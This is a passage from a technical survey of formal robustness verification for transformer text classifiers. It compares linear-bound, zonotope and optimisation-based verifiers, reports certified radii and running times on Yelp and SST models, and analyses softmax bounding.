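The main experiments used models with up to three layers and ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens. For each word in turn, Shi, Zhang and colleagues computed the certified radius with CROWN-BaF and with interval propagation. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the prediction. The averages under $\ell_2$ were:

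| Model | Intervals | CROWN-BaF | Nearest harmful word | CROWN-BaF as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 layer | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
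| SST, 3 layers | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

For a three-layer transformer on Yelp, linear bounds certify a radius about a hundred million times larger than intervals do, but that radius is still only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Some of the gap may be real fragility, because a point in the embedding space that is not a word could change the prediction at a shorter distance. But as depth increases, the certified radius falls by a factor of almost seven while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes, so looser bounds probably explain most of the fall.

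The other norms gave lower percentages. On the three-layer Yelp model, the certified radius was 2% of the distance to the nearest harmful word under $\ell_1$ and 3% under $\ell_\infty$. When two words could change at once in sentences of at most 16 tokens, the average $\ell_2$ radius on that model was 0.035.

Loose bounds can still rank words correctly. SST includes human sentiment labels for single words, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues used to score each word from 0 to 2 by its distance from neutral. Across 100 sentences, the word with the smallest certified radius in each sentence (relative to the length of its embedding) scored 0.57 on average, and the word with the largest scored 0.01. Ranking words by gradient size separated them much less well, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40. This test used a one-layer model, where the bounds are tightest.

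All these radii depend on a change to the architecture. A standard transformer repeatedly normalises its vectors by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues left out the division. The standard deviation is calculated from squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is zero whenever the number squared could be positive or negative. The lower bound on the standard deviation can therefore be close to zero, which makes the upper bound on the quotient very large.

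On the one-layer Yelp model with standard normalisation, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 0.019, about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest harmful word (15.4). Removing the division by the standard deviation raised this share to 48% and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.5%. Later verifiers also omitted the division, so their certificates do not apply to transformers with standard normalisation.

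### Multi-norm zonotopes

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) replaced linear bounds with zonotopes, which DeepZ uses for ordinary networks. Values in a zonotope can share noise symbols, so a zonotope can represent a query and a key as depending on the same embedding.

In an ordinary zonotope, each noise symbol varies between −1 and 1 independently of the others. That describes an $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly, but an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ ball has to sit inside a much larger box. DeepT, the verifier that Bonaert and colleagues built, uses "multi-norm" zonotopes to avoid this. They have a second group of symbols $\phi$, which share a joint limit:

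$$v = c + a \cdot \phi + b \cdot e, \qquad \|\phi\|_p \le 1, \quad e_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The symbols $\phi$ describe the perturbation, and the symbols $e$ represent the approximation errors that accumulate in the network. By Hölder's inequality, $v$ lies within $\|a\|_q + \|b\|_1$ of its centre $c$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is again the dual norm. For example, if 256 embedding coordinates vary in a ball of radius 1, an ordinary zonotope allows their sum to move by 256 in either direction. A multi-norm zonotope gives the exact limits, 16 under $\ell_2$ and 1 under $\ell_1$.

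### Multiplying two zonotopes

Addition of zonotopes is exact, but multiplication is not, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes in its survey of these operations. To see why, write each factor as its centre plus a part that contains all its noise symbols, $q = c + r$ and $k = c' + r'$. Then

$$qk = cc' + c\,r' + c'\,r + r\,r'.$$

The first three terms are linear in the noise symbols, so a zonotope can represent them exactly. The last term, $rr'$, is quadratic, so the verifier computes an interval that contains it, adds the interval's midpoint to the centre, and adds a new noise symbol to cover the rest.

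The cheap way to find that interval is to multiply the largest possible size of $r$ by the largest possible size of $r'$. For $q$ in $[-1, 2]$ and $k$ in $[0, 3]$, set $q = 0.5 + 1.5e_1$ and $k = 1.5 + 1.5e_2$. The quadratic term $2.25\,e_1e_2$ lies between −2.25 and 2.25, so the product becomes

$$0.75 + 2.25\,e_1 + 0.75\,e_2 + 2.25\,e_3.$$

Rewritten in terms of $q$ and $k$, this means

$$1.5q + 0.5k - 3 \;\le\; qk \;\le\; 1.5q + 0.5k + 1.5.$$

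These are the average of the two lower planes and the average of the two upper planes. The fast zonotope product therefore amounts to another fixed rule, with the same mean gap as CROWN-BaF's but half the worst-case error. It also treats $q$ and $-q$ alike, so it does not depend on arbitrary signs as CROWN-BaF does.

A more careful method expands $rr'$ into separate terms and bounds $e_i^2$ by $[0, 1]$ and $e_ie_j$, for $i \neq j$, by $[-1, 1]$. If $q$ and $k$ both equal $x = e_1$, the quadratic term is $e_1^2$, and the product becomes $0.5 + 0.5e_2$, whose range is exactly $[0, 1]$. Product planes cannot use this information because they are built on the separate ranges of $q$ and $k$, so they allow the product to reach −1.

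The careful method considers every pair of noise symbols. With 1,000 symbols, that is about half a million pairs for each product. DeepT has a fast and a precise variant, which balance speed and precision differently. Polynomial zonotopes keep terms like $e_1e_2$ instead of replacing them. This makes multiplication exact, but each multiplication can create many more terms.

### Limiting the noise symbols

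Even multiplication rules that take little compute add symbols quickly. A layer with four heads and a total width of 256 computes 4,096 scores and 8,192 outputs for a sentence of 32 tokens. If each of these dot products adds one new symbol, the layer adds 12,288, and the softmax and the ReLUs add more. Every later value may need a coefficient for each of these symbols.

Verifiers therefore discard some symbols, which Albarghouthi describes as a common heuristic for keeping zonotope analysis fast. They can do this soundly by replacing the discarded terms in each value with its own new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the discarded coefficients. Each value keeps the same range, but the relations between values that came from the discarded symbols are lost. For instance, if $v_1$ and $v_2$ both equal $e_1 + 0.1e_2$, their difference is 0. After the verifier discards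 $e_2$, they become $e_1 + 0.1e_3$ and $e_1 + 0.1e_4$, and their difference can be anywhere in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Discarding symbols with small coefficients limits this loss of precision. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attributes DeepT's efficiency to this reduction in symbols.

Sharing symbols does not stop errors from growing with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagated a related kind of zonotope through a four-layer transformer with only four tokens and vectors of length 8. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the share of queries it could certify for one property fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and to zero at layer 3. Linearising all the layers at once restored certification in every case. But the version used in practice estimates the linearisation error from 30 samples and a safety factor of 1.5, which does not give a sound bound.

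### Is DeepT tighter than CROWN-BaF?

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. Later papers seem to disagree about this. Zhang, Shen and colleagues write that DeepT is more precise but slower than CROWN-BaF. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT does not beat the backward method of Shi, Zhang and colleagues but is more efficient.

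The two statements are compatible if they refer to different versions of the 2020 method. Zhang, Shen and colleagues name the combined scheme, whereas Huang and colleagues refer to backward propagation. DeepT would then lie between these two versions in precision and speed, which fits the order of their running times. The instructions in the *DeepT* code repository also group the fast variant with CROWN-BaF, as these two need only 11 GB of graphics memory, compared with 24 GB for the full set of experiments. Neither later paper specifies the DeepT variant.

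On the small models of 2020, the combined and fully backward schemes gave nearly identical radii, which leaves no room for a third method between them. For this reading to hold, the combined scheme must lose more precision on other models, probably deeper ones, since each attention layer's forward bounds build on those of the layer before.

DeepT also certified a more concrete kind of robustness, in which an attacker may replace any or all of the words in a sentence with synonyms. Ten words with four synonyms each give $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, different sentences, and an abstraction covers all of them in one analysis. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

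### Choosing a plane for each product: r-BuFFeT

CROWN-BaF uses the same pair of planes for every product, even where the other pair would be tighter. Liu and colleagues' rule-based verifier, r-BuFFeT, chooses for each product separately. Let $a$ be CROWN-BaF's upper plane and $b$ the other upper plane. As with the lower planes, a ReLU can express the tighter of the two at each point:

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

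If $a \le b$, the ReLU is 0 and the result is $a$. Otherwise the ReLU outputs $a - b$, and subtracting that leaves $b$.Because the ReLU has a minus sign, an upper bound on this expression needs only a lower bound on the ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with the line of slope $\alpha$ again gives a mixture of the two planes:

$$xy \;\le\; a - \alpha(a - b) = (1 - \alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b.$$

The lower planes also need only the ReLU's lower line, not the chord. The verifier uses CROWN-BaF's plane when $\alpha = 0$ and the other plane when $\alpha = 1$.

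To set $\alpha$, r-BuFFeT computes bounds $l$ and $u$ on the difference $a - b$ and applies DeepPoly's area rule to them. This is sensible because the rule selects $a$ when $a - b$ is mostly negative, which is when $a$ is mostly the tighter plane.

### When the rule has nothing to choose between

The published formula for $l$ and $u$ evaluates $a - b$ at the ends of the ranges of $q$ and $k$. If these are the same ranges that define the planes, the limits are symmetric around zero, as they were for the lower planes, and the area rule ties. For $q$ in $[-1, 2]$ and $k$ in $[0, 3]$, the upper planes are $a = 3q - k + 3$ and $b = 2k$, so

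$$a - b = 3q - 3k + 3.$$

This runs from −9 to 9. The limits are symmetric because the two planes have the same height at the centre of the rectangle. Their difference is a linear function that is 0 there, so it takes opposite values at opposite corners. Liu and colleagues give no rule for $|l| = |u|$. They use different symbols for the two sets of ranges in their formula but define both as the bounds of the same query and key entries.

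Computing the range of $a - b$ jointly, as a function of the input, does not help in the first layer, because $q$ and $k$ are exactly affine in the embedding there and a norm ball is symmetric around its centre. For example, if $q = 0.5 + 1.5x_1$ and $k = 1.5 + 0.5x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$, then $q$ and $k$ have the same separate ranges as before, and $a - b = 3x_1 - 3x_2$. The joint range is $[-6, 6]$, which is narrower but still symmetric around zero.

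The tie can break once the verifier has relaxed something. Let $q = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 1$ and $k = 1.5x + 1.5$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. If the ReLU's lower line is 0, the separate ranges are again $[-1, 2]$ and $[0, 3]$, so the published formula still ties. A joint calculation uses the linear bounds on $q$ instead:

- The chord gives $q \le 1.5x + 0.5$, so $a - b \le 3(1.5x + 0.5) - 3(1.5x + 1.5) + 3 = 0$.
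- The lower line gives $q \ge -1$, so $a - b \ge -4.5x - 4.5$, which is never below −9.

The difference therefore lies in $[-9, 0]$, so $a$ is at least as tight as $b$ for every input. The rule takes $\alpha = 0$, and this choice matters. At $x = 0$ the true product is −1.5, which $a$ matches exactly, while $b$ gives 3.

The paper does not explain how r-BuFFeT resolves the tie. Its certified radii differ from CROWN-BaF's, so it cannot always fall back on $\alpha = 0$. It might compute joint ranges in later operations, where relaxed bounds make those ranges asymmetric. Liu and colleagues attribute its extra running time to computing the ranges, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

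If ties instead go to $\alpha = 1$, r-BuFFeT would always use the alternative planes. That should bring no systematic gain on the scores, because changing the signs of $q$ and $k$ swaps the two pairs of planes. It could bring a gain where attention weights multiply values, because weights are never negative and so their signs can't be changed in the same way.

### Measured gains of r-BuFFeT

Liu and colleagues compared r-BuFFeT with a baseline, CROWN-BaF, on ten models, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. For each dataset, four of the models were standard transformers with one, two, three and six layers. These all had eight attention heads, a hidden size of 512 and normalisation without the division. The fifth was TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers. Each model had 140 verification tasks, 1,400 in total, each allowing one word to change within an $\ell_1$ ball.

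With one layer, r-BuFFeT's certified radii were close to the baseline's on SST and slightly larger on Yelp. The advantage grew with depth, and the largest improvement was a factor of 1.8, on some tasks with six layers. This growth is consistent with either explanation of the tie, since a deeper model has more products to bound and each improvement narrows the ranges used in later layers.

On a few tasks, r-BuFFeT certified a smaller radius than the baseline. This happened with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT on both datasets. Liu and colleagues expected some failures, because the area rule is a heuristic and can pick the worse bound, as it can for ReLU activations.

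The additional cost is small. Finding one certified radius took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as with the baseline:

| Model | SST, CROWN-BaF | SST, r-BuFFeT | Yelp, CROWN-BaF | Yelp, r-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 0.08 s | 0.13 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 0.17 s | 0.23 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 0.92 s | 1.26 s |
| 6 layers | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 8.05 s | 9.43 s |
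| TinyBERT | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 2.29 s | 3.34 s |

The area rule always sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, so r-BuFFeT never mixes the two planes, even where only a mixture would prove the property. Liu and colleagues' second verifier, o-BuFFeT, searches over the mixtures.

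## How are optimisation-based methods extended to transformers?

In a ReLU network, an optimisation-based verifier adjusts the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line. In an attention layer, it can also adjust how it mixes the two lower planes that bound each product with each other, and likewise the two upper planes. Three papers published between 2024 and 2026 do this. Their formulas look different, but their methods search the same family of bounds.

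### One family in three notations

The oldest version of this extension is in an appendix to the 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues on GenBaB, a verifier that is mainly a method for splitting queries into cases. The tool they built on could already tune the lines that bound ReLU, but not the planes that bound products. GenBaB mixes these planes, using one weight for the lower bound and another for the upper. Huang and colleagues published the same mixtures in March 2026 in a verifier called PBverifierI (the I stands for interpolation). In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published o-BuFFeT, in which they derive the mixtures from ReLU.

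Let $P_1$ be the lower plane that CROWN-BaF always uses and $P_2$ the other one. Liu and colleagues write a mixture as $(1-\alpha)P_1 + \alpha P_2$. GenBaB puts its parameter on $P_1$ instead, and PBverifierI's parameter runs from −1 to 1. The conversion is

$$\alpha_{\text{o-BuFFeT}} \;=\; 1 - \alpha_{\text{GenBaB}} \;=\; \frac{1 + \alpha_{\text{PBverifierI}}}{2},$$

and it also holds for the upper planes. For a query entry $q$ in $[-1, 2]$ and a key entry $k$ in $[0, 3]$, it gives:

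| Lower bound on $qk$ | GenBaB | PBverifierI | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-k$ (CROWN-BaF's plane) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $0.75q - 0.25k - 1.5$ | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| $1.5q + 0.5k - 3$ (even mixture) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $3q + 2k - 6$ (the other plane) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The papers hardly refer to one another. Huang and colleagues do not cite GenBaB, while Liu and colleagues cite it only for splitting into cases and do not cite Huang and colleagues. None of the three papers compares one tuned version with another. Both 2026 papers use CROWN-BaF's fixed planes as their baseline, and Shi and colleagues compare GenBaB with DeepT. Since the available planes are identical, any difference in precision on the same model would have to come from the rest of the verifier: where the search starts, what it maximises, how long it runs and which other relaxations it tunes. GenBaB tunes the mixtures together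 with the lines for activation functions. The other two verifiers tune only the products and take their remaining bounds from earlier work.

### The search loop

The search uses the same loop as α-CROWN. The verifier propagates the bounds, updates the parameters using the gradient of the margin's lower bound $L$, and stops once $L > 0$. The propagation through attention is different. Every product has two parameters, one for its lower mixture and one for its upper mixture. At each attention layer, the verifier computes the limits of the factors, builds the four planes from those limits, and uses the current parameters to mix the planes. The resulting bounds are again sound for every permitted setting of the parameters.

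Products give the optimiser more to adjust than ReLUs do. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that a ReLU has only one adjustable line, the lower one. A product's lower and upper planes are both adjustable, so the optimiser has a plane to tune whatever the sign of the product's coefficient.

The number of parameters is also much larger. A 32-token sentence involves about half a million products per layer, each with two parameters, which makes about a million parameters per layer. Tuning the bounds of every hidden value separately would multiply this number again. *Bound Options*, the manual for the auto_LiRPA software library that GenBaB uses, describes a setting that makes all the values in a layer share one set of parameters. This saves memory but loosens the bounds slightly.

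A single product is enough to show the search at work. Take $q$ and $k$ as above, varying independently, and the margin $qk - 1.5q - 0.5k + 3.5$, whose true minimum is 0.5. In o-BuFFeT's notation, replacing $qk$ with the mixture gives

$$(3\alpha - 1.5)(q + k) + 3.5 - 6\alpha, \qquad L(\alpha) = 0.5 - 9\,|\alpha - 0.5|.$$

CROWN-BaF's plane, $\alpha = 0$, gives a bound of −4. If each step raises $\alpha$ by 0.05, the bound is −0.4 after eight steps and 0.05 after nine. The search then stops at $\alpha = 0.45$, because a positive bound proves the property.

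Liu and colleagues minimise a loss, $\log(1 + e^{-L})$, instead of maximising $L$ directly. The loss falls as $L$ rises, so the two objectives have the same optimum, but the loss flattens once $L$ is well above zero. They use Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks that adapts the step size for each parameter.

Huang and colleagues maximise $L$ itself. To keep each parameter in range, they write it as a sigmoid function of an unrestricted number $\lambda$:

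$$\alpha_{\text{PBverifierI}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\lambda}} - 1.$$

The optimiser can then move $\lambda$ freely, and no step can produce an unsound plane.

Implementations also differ in whether they tune the intermediate bounds. In o-BuFFeT, changing an early mixture changes the limits of every later query and key, and therefore the planes. By default, auto_LiRPA keeps the intermediate bounds fixed and tunes only the final bound, which reduces the computation per step but loses some precision.

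### Why the starting values matter

If the margin is a weighted sum of products whose factors are linear in the input, then for any fixed input the lower bound on the margin is linear in the mixture weights. $L$ is the minimum of these linear functions over the inputs, so it is concave, and a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

This changes as soon as one product feeds into another, because the two weights then multiply each other. Suppose one layer computes $s = xy$, the next computes $sz$, and the margin is

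$$h = xyz - x - y - z + 2.5, \qquad x, y, z \in [0, 1].$$

The true minimum is 0.5. Over these ranges, the lower planes for $xy$ are 0 and $x + y - 1$, so a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the second is $\alpha(x + y - 1)$. The corner products put $s$ in $[0, 1]$, so the mixture for $sz$ is $\gamma(s + z - 1)$. Substituting one into the other gives

$$h \;\ge\; \alpha\gamma(x + y - 1) + \gamma(z - 1) - x - y - z + 2.5.$$

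The right-hand side is lowest at $x = y = z = 1$, which gives $L = \alpha\gamma - 0.5$.

$L$ equals the exact minimum when both weights are 1. CROWN-BaF sets both to 0, which gives $L = -0.5$ and a false alarm. When both are 0.5, $L$ is −0.25, which is below the average of the other two values, so $L$ is not concave.

The gradient is also zero when both weights are 0, because changing $\alpha$ alone has no effect while $\gamma = 0$, and vice versa. A search that starts from CROWN-BaF's planes therefore never changes the weights. If both weights start at 0.5 and rise by 0.1 per step, the third step gives $L = 0.14$, which proves the property.

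The search stalls completely only because all the lower limits are 0, which makes the starting planes constant. A real transformer has many parameters, and some will usually have a nonzero gradient. But starting planes that are sensible for each product separately can still be a poor starting point for the search.

The published verifiers start in different places:

- PBverifierI starts at $\lambda = -4$, which gives the alternative plane a weight of only 0.018, so the first bounds are almost CROWN-BaF's.
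- In the runs that Liu and colleagues plot, o-BuFFeT starts from random weights.
- auto_LiRPA runs CROWN once and starts from the relaxations that CROWN's rule selects.

Starting near the baseline gives the search a reasonable initial bound, but it also makes the gradients small, because the sigmoid is about 14 times flatter at $\lambda = -4$ than at $\lambda = 0$. On the three-factor example, plain gradient ascent with Huang and colleagues' step size of 0.2 would initially change each $\lambda$ by less than 0.0001 per step. Adam would move faster because it rescales small gradients.

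Random weights avoid the flat region but usually give a worse first bound, and the optimiser may need many steps to match the fixed rule's bound. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's weights as future work.

The default learning rate in auto_LiRPA is 0.5, so Adam's first step can move a weight halfway across its range. The rate then shrinks by 2% per step, to about 0.07 after 100 steps. Steps this large can overshoot, so by default the library returns the best setting it has saved, which may not be the last.

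### Tangents to a curved bound

Huang and colleagues built a second verifier, PBverifierT, which uses tangent planes to their convex quadratic lower bound on $xy$ and tunes the point of tangency. For upper bounds, it does the same with a concave function above $xy$.

These tangents are easiest to compare with mixtures after rescaling. Let $s$ and $t$ be the positions of $x$ and $y$ in their intervals, scaled so that each runs from −1 to 1. If the intervals have midpoints $m_x, m_y$ and half-widths $\epsilon_x, \epsilon_y$, then

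$$xy = m_x m_y + m_y\epsilon_x s + m_x\epsilon_y t + \epsilon_x\epsilon_y\, st.$$

Only the last term is nonlinear, so bounding $xy$ amounts to bounding $st$. In these coordinates, the quadratic bound is $(s+t)^2/2 - 1$. The two families of planes are

$$\text{tangent: } \; w(s + t) - \frac{w^2}{2} - 1, \qquad \text{mixture: } \; a(s + t) - 1.$$

Here $a$ is PBverifierI's parameter, which lies between −1 and 1, and $w$ is the sum of the tangent point's two coordinates, which lies between −2 and 2. PBverifierT tunes both coordinates for each plane, but only their sum affects the result.

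Since every tangent is a sound plane, some mixture must be at least as high everywhere on the rectangle. In these coordinates it is easy to find:

- If $w$ is between −1 and 1, take $a = w$. The two planes are parallel, and the mixture is higher by $w^2/2$.
- If $w$ is above 1, take $a = 1$. The mixture is higher by $(1 - w)(s + t) + w^2/2$. This is smallest at the corner $s = t = 1$, where it equals $(w - 2)^2/2$, which is never negative.
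- If $w$ is below −1, take $a = -1$. The same calculation applies at the opposite corner.

The two families share only the even mixture, at $w = 0$. PBverifierT starts there, and any nonzero $w$ lowers the plane's average height. On the original scale, the mean gap is $\epsilon_x\epsilon_y(1 + w^2/2)$, compared with a constant $\epsilon_x\epsilon_y$ for mixtures. Although the quadratic function fits the product more closely than a plane does, its tangents do not.

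PBverifierT cannot reproduce the lower plane of the baseline, CROWN-BaF. In scaled coordinates, that plane is $-(s + t) - 1$. PBverifierT's tangent with the same slopes is $-(s + t) - 1.5$, which is lower everywhere and so gives a looser bound. PBverifierT should therefore perform worse than CROWN-BaF wherever the fixed plane is a good choice.

As before, the comparison holds only on the rectangle, and backward propagation can use values outside it. The searches can also end at different local optima. For both reasons, tangents could still do better on some queries.

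### Gains from PBverifierT and PBverifierI

Huang and colleagues tested both verifiers on models with the same design as the 2020 models. They took 20 correctly classified sentences from each dataset and perturbed one word at a time, which gave 60 tasks for each Yelp model and 50 for each SST model. The table shows average certified $\ell_2$ radii, with CROWN-BaF's fixed planes as the baseline.

| Model | Fixed planes | Tangents | Mixtures | Gain from mixtures |
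|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

Mixtures had the highest average radius on every model, including under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. Their gain over the fixed planes ranged from 0.3% to 10% across all three norms. On the three-layer Yelp model, for example, the average $\ell_1$ radius rose from 0.6528 to 0.7148.

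Tangents did worse than mixtures on average in every setting, as the comparison of the two families suggests. On the one-layer SST model, they also did clearly worse than the fixed planes, with an $\ell_2$ radius 8% smaller. But they had the largest radius on some tasks, including 20 of the 60 for the one-layer Yelp model under $\ell_2$. These exceptions must be due to the values outside the rectangle or where the searches ended.

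The improvement from mixtures was consistent on deeper models. PBverifierI certified the largest radius on 58 of 60 tasks for the three-layer Yelp model and on 44 of 50 for the three-layer SST model, under each norm. On the one-layer SST model under $\ell_1$, however, it won 21 tasks and the fixed planes won 22. PBverifierI can imitate the fixed planes almost exactly, so Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to the non-convex search. (Their results also credit PBverifierI with 54 wins on 50 tasks in one setting, so the win counts contain at least one error.)

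Huang and colleagues report that their method did better than the baseline in more than 85% of cases, counting any larger radius as better, however small the difference. This does not mean that tuning can prove 85% of the queries on which fixed planes fail, although a sentence in their introduction could be read that way.

These gains are modest compared with the gap that remains. On the three-layer Yelp model from 2020, CROWN-BaF's $\ell_2$ radius was about 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. A 9% gain would raise that to just over 7%.

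In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tuned the parameters to make the ranges inside the network as narrow as possible, ignoring margins. They used three-layer models and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3, larger than either model's average certified radius. Both tuned verifiers produced narrower ranges than the fixed planes did, and their advantage increased with depth.

One query on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds with the tuned verifiers and up to 21 seconds with the fixed planes. Finding one certified radius by binary search requires about 15 queries, so it could take up to 25 minutes with the tuned verifiers and about five with the fixed planes.

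### Gains from o-BuFFeT

Liu and colleagues ran o-BuFFeT on the same ten models and 1,400 tasks as r-BuFFeT. On the one-layer models, its certified radii were similar to CROWN-BaF's for SST and slightly larger for Yelp. The advantage grew with depth. On six-layer models, o-BuFFeT's radius was up to 3.6 times CROWN-BaF's, compared with up to 1.8 times for r-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7.

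These ratios are best cases. In Liu and colleagues' plots of the full distributions, o-BuFFeT's median radius is consistently higher than r-BuFFeT's, but the largest radii improve much more than the median. The figure of 3.6 is therefore not directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' gains of 0.3 to 10%, which are averages on models with at most three layers. Average gains might also be larger on six-layer models.

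The search ended with a smaller radius than the baseline's on only one task, with the three-layer Yelp model. A verifier could avoid such losses by also running CROWN-BaF on each query and accepting a proof from either method. Both are sound, and the extra run would take about as much computation as one step of the search.

The precision is expensive. The next table gives the average time to find one certified radius with o-BuFFeT, and the ratio to CROWN-BaF's time.

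| Model | SST, time | SST, ratio | Yelp, time | Yelp, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 5.8 s | 96.2 | 2.7 s | 33.5 |
| 2 layers | 14.7 s | 86.5 | 13.0 s | 76.3 |
| 3 layers | 101.7 s | 96.9 | 77.6 s | 84.4 |
| 6 layers | 973.5 s | 85.5 | 673.4 s | 83.7 |
| TinyBERT | 281.1 s | 65.4 | 175.4 s | 76.6 |

On the six-layer SST model, o-BuFFeT took 16 minutes to find a radius that CROWN-BaF found in 11.4 seconds. This slowdown does not grow with depth, which is encouraging for larger models, but a model that is already slow to verify with fixed planes will still take dozens of times longer when the planes are tuned.

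Liu and colleagues attribute the ratio to the number of steps. One step requires roughly as much computation as one run of the baseline, so they conclude that a query takes between about 33 and 97 steps on average.

They also plot the margin's lower bound during three searches on Yelp, which they ran for 1,000 steps without stopping at a proof. In one, the random starting weights gave a bound far below the baseline's. The bound became positive after about 100 steps but overtook the baseline only after about 600. In another, the baseline's bound was negative, so CROWN-BaF could not prove the property, but o-BuFFeT's bound became positive after about 800 steps.

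These curves confirm that tuning can turn a false alarm into a proof, but they are hard to reconcile with an average of fewer than 100 steps. The search can certify a larger radius than the baseline only if it reaches a higher bound than the baseline at that radius, and in the first plot this took about 600 steps. The searches behind the certified radii may have converged faster than the plotted ones, or many short searches at easy radii may have lowered the average.

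Liu and colleagues also measured average gains at a fixed radius, in a small test on the three-layer SST model. They ran 100 steps of Adam from CROWN-BaF's planes, which improved the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. The bound improved more when they kept the planes fixed and used a tighter softmax relaxation. GenBaB's results on vision transformers also suggest that tuning alone has a limited effect, since most of the additional proofs came from splitting queries into cases.

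## How much imprecision comes from the softmax?

PBverifierI and o-BuFFeT tune the planes for an attention layer's multiplications, but they bound the softmax between those multiplications with fixed formulas from earlier work. A ReLU has one input, but each attention weight $a_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_r e^{s_r}$ depends on all $n$ of a token's scores. As a function of its own score, a weight follows an S-shaped curve, convex where the weight is below 1/2 and concave where it is above. Verifiers handle such curves in one dimension by distinguishing three cases (convex, concave or mixed). Zhang, Shen and colleagues point out that doing this for every score would produce up to $3^n$ cases. Bounding each weight separately also loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

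### Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product

Shi, Zhang and colleagues avoided the $n$-dimensional problem by splitting the softmax into simpler operations:

1. Bound each exponential with a chord above and a tangent below.
2. Add the bounds to obtain linear bounds on the denominator.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the denominator, again with a chord and a tangent.
4. Multiply the exponential by the reciprocal, using the same product planes as for queries and keys.

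Each step uses a fixed formula and adds its own error to the errors from earlier steps. Suppose two scores vary independently in $[0, \ln 3]$. Their exponentials $E_1$ and $E_2$ then lie in $[1, 3]$, the sum $S$ of the exponentials lies in $[2, 6]$, and its reciprocal $R$ lies in $[1/6, 1/2]$. The true softmax weights lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

At the centre of this range, where both scores are $\tfrac12\ln 3$, both weights are exactly 0.5. With tangents that touch the curves at the centre, the four steps give:

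- $1.73 \le E_1 \le 2$, and the same for $E_2$;
- $3.46 \le S \le 4$;
- $0.577 - S/12 \le R \le 0.667 - S/12$, so $0.244 \le R \le 0.378$;
- $a_1 \le E_1/2 + R - 1/2 \le 0.88$ and $a_1 \ge E_1/6 + R - 1/6 \ge 0.37$.

By symmetry, $a_2$ has the same bounds. The bounds therefore allow the two weights to add up to anything from 0.73 to 1.76, although the scores are fixed and the true sum is 1. Elsewhere in the range, the upper bound on a single weight reaches 1.38, although a softmax weight cannot exceed 1.

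DeepT uses a shorter route. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_i}$ gives

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\sum_r e^{s_r - s_i}},$$

which needs no final multiplication. DeepT also enforces the constraint that the weights add up to 1, which the 2020 verifier does not.

Both routes have trouble with wide score ranges. A tangent that touches $e^s$ at $s = t$ is negative for every $s$ below $t - 1$, so the lower bound on the denominator can fall below zero, and the reciprocal then has no finite upper bound. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason for abandoning the decomposition. The usual remedy keeps $t$ within 1 of the lower limit, but this makes the tangent very loose at the upper limit. On $[-2, 2]$, the tangent at $-1$ gives 1.5 at $s = 2$, where the exponential is 7.4.

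### Log-sum-exp bounds

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, by Wei, Wu and colleagues, starts from a different expression for the same weight:

$$a_1 = \exp\Big(s_1 - \log \sum_r e^{s_r}\Big).$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials ("log-sum-exp") is convex, so the exponent in this formula is concave. For an upper bound, Wei and colleagues keep the exponent exact and replace only the outer exponential with a chord. The result is a concave function of the scores. For a lower bound, they replace each exponential in the sum with its chord $C_r$, which gives

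$$a_1 \ge \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_r C_r(s_r)}.$$

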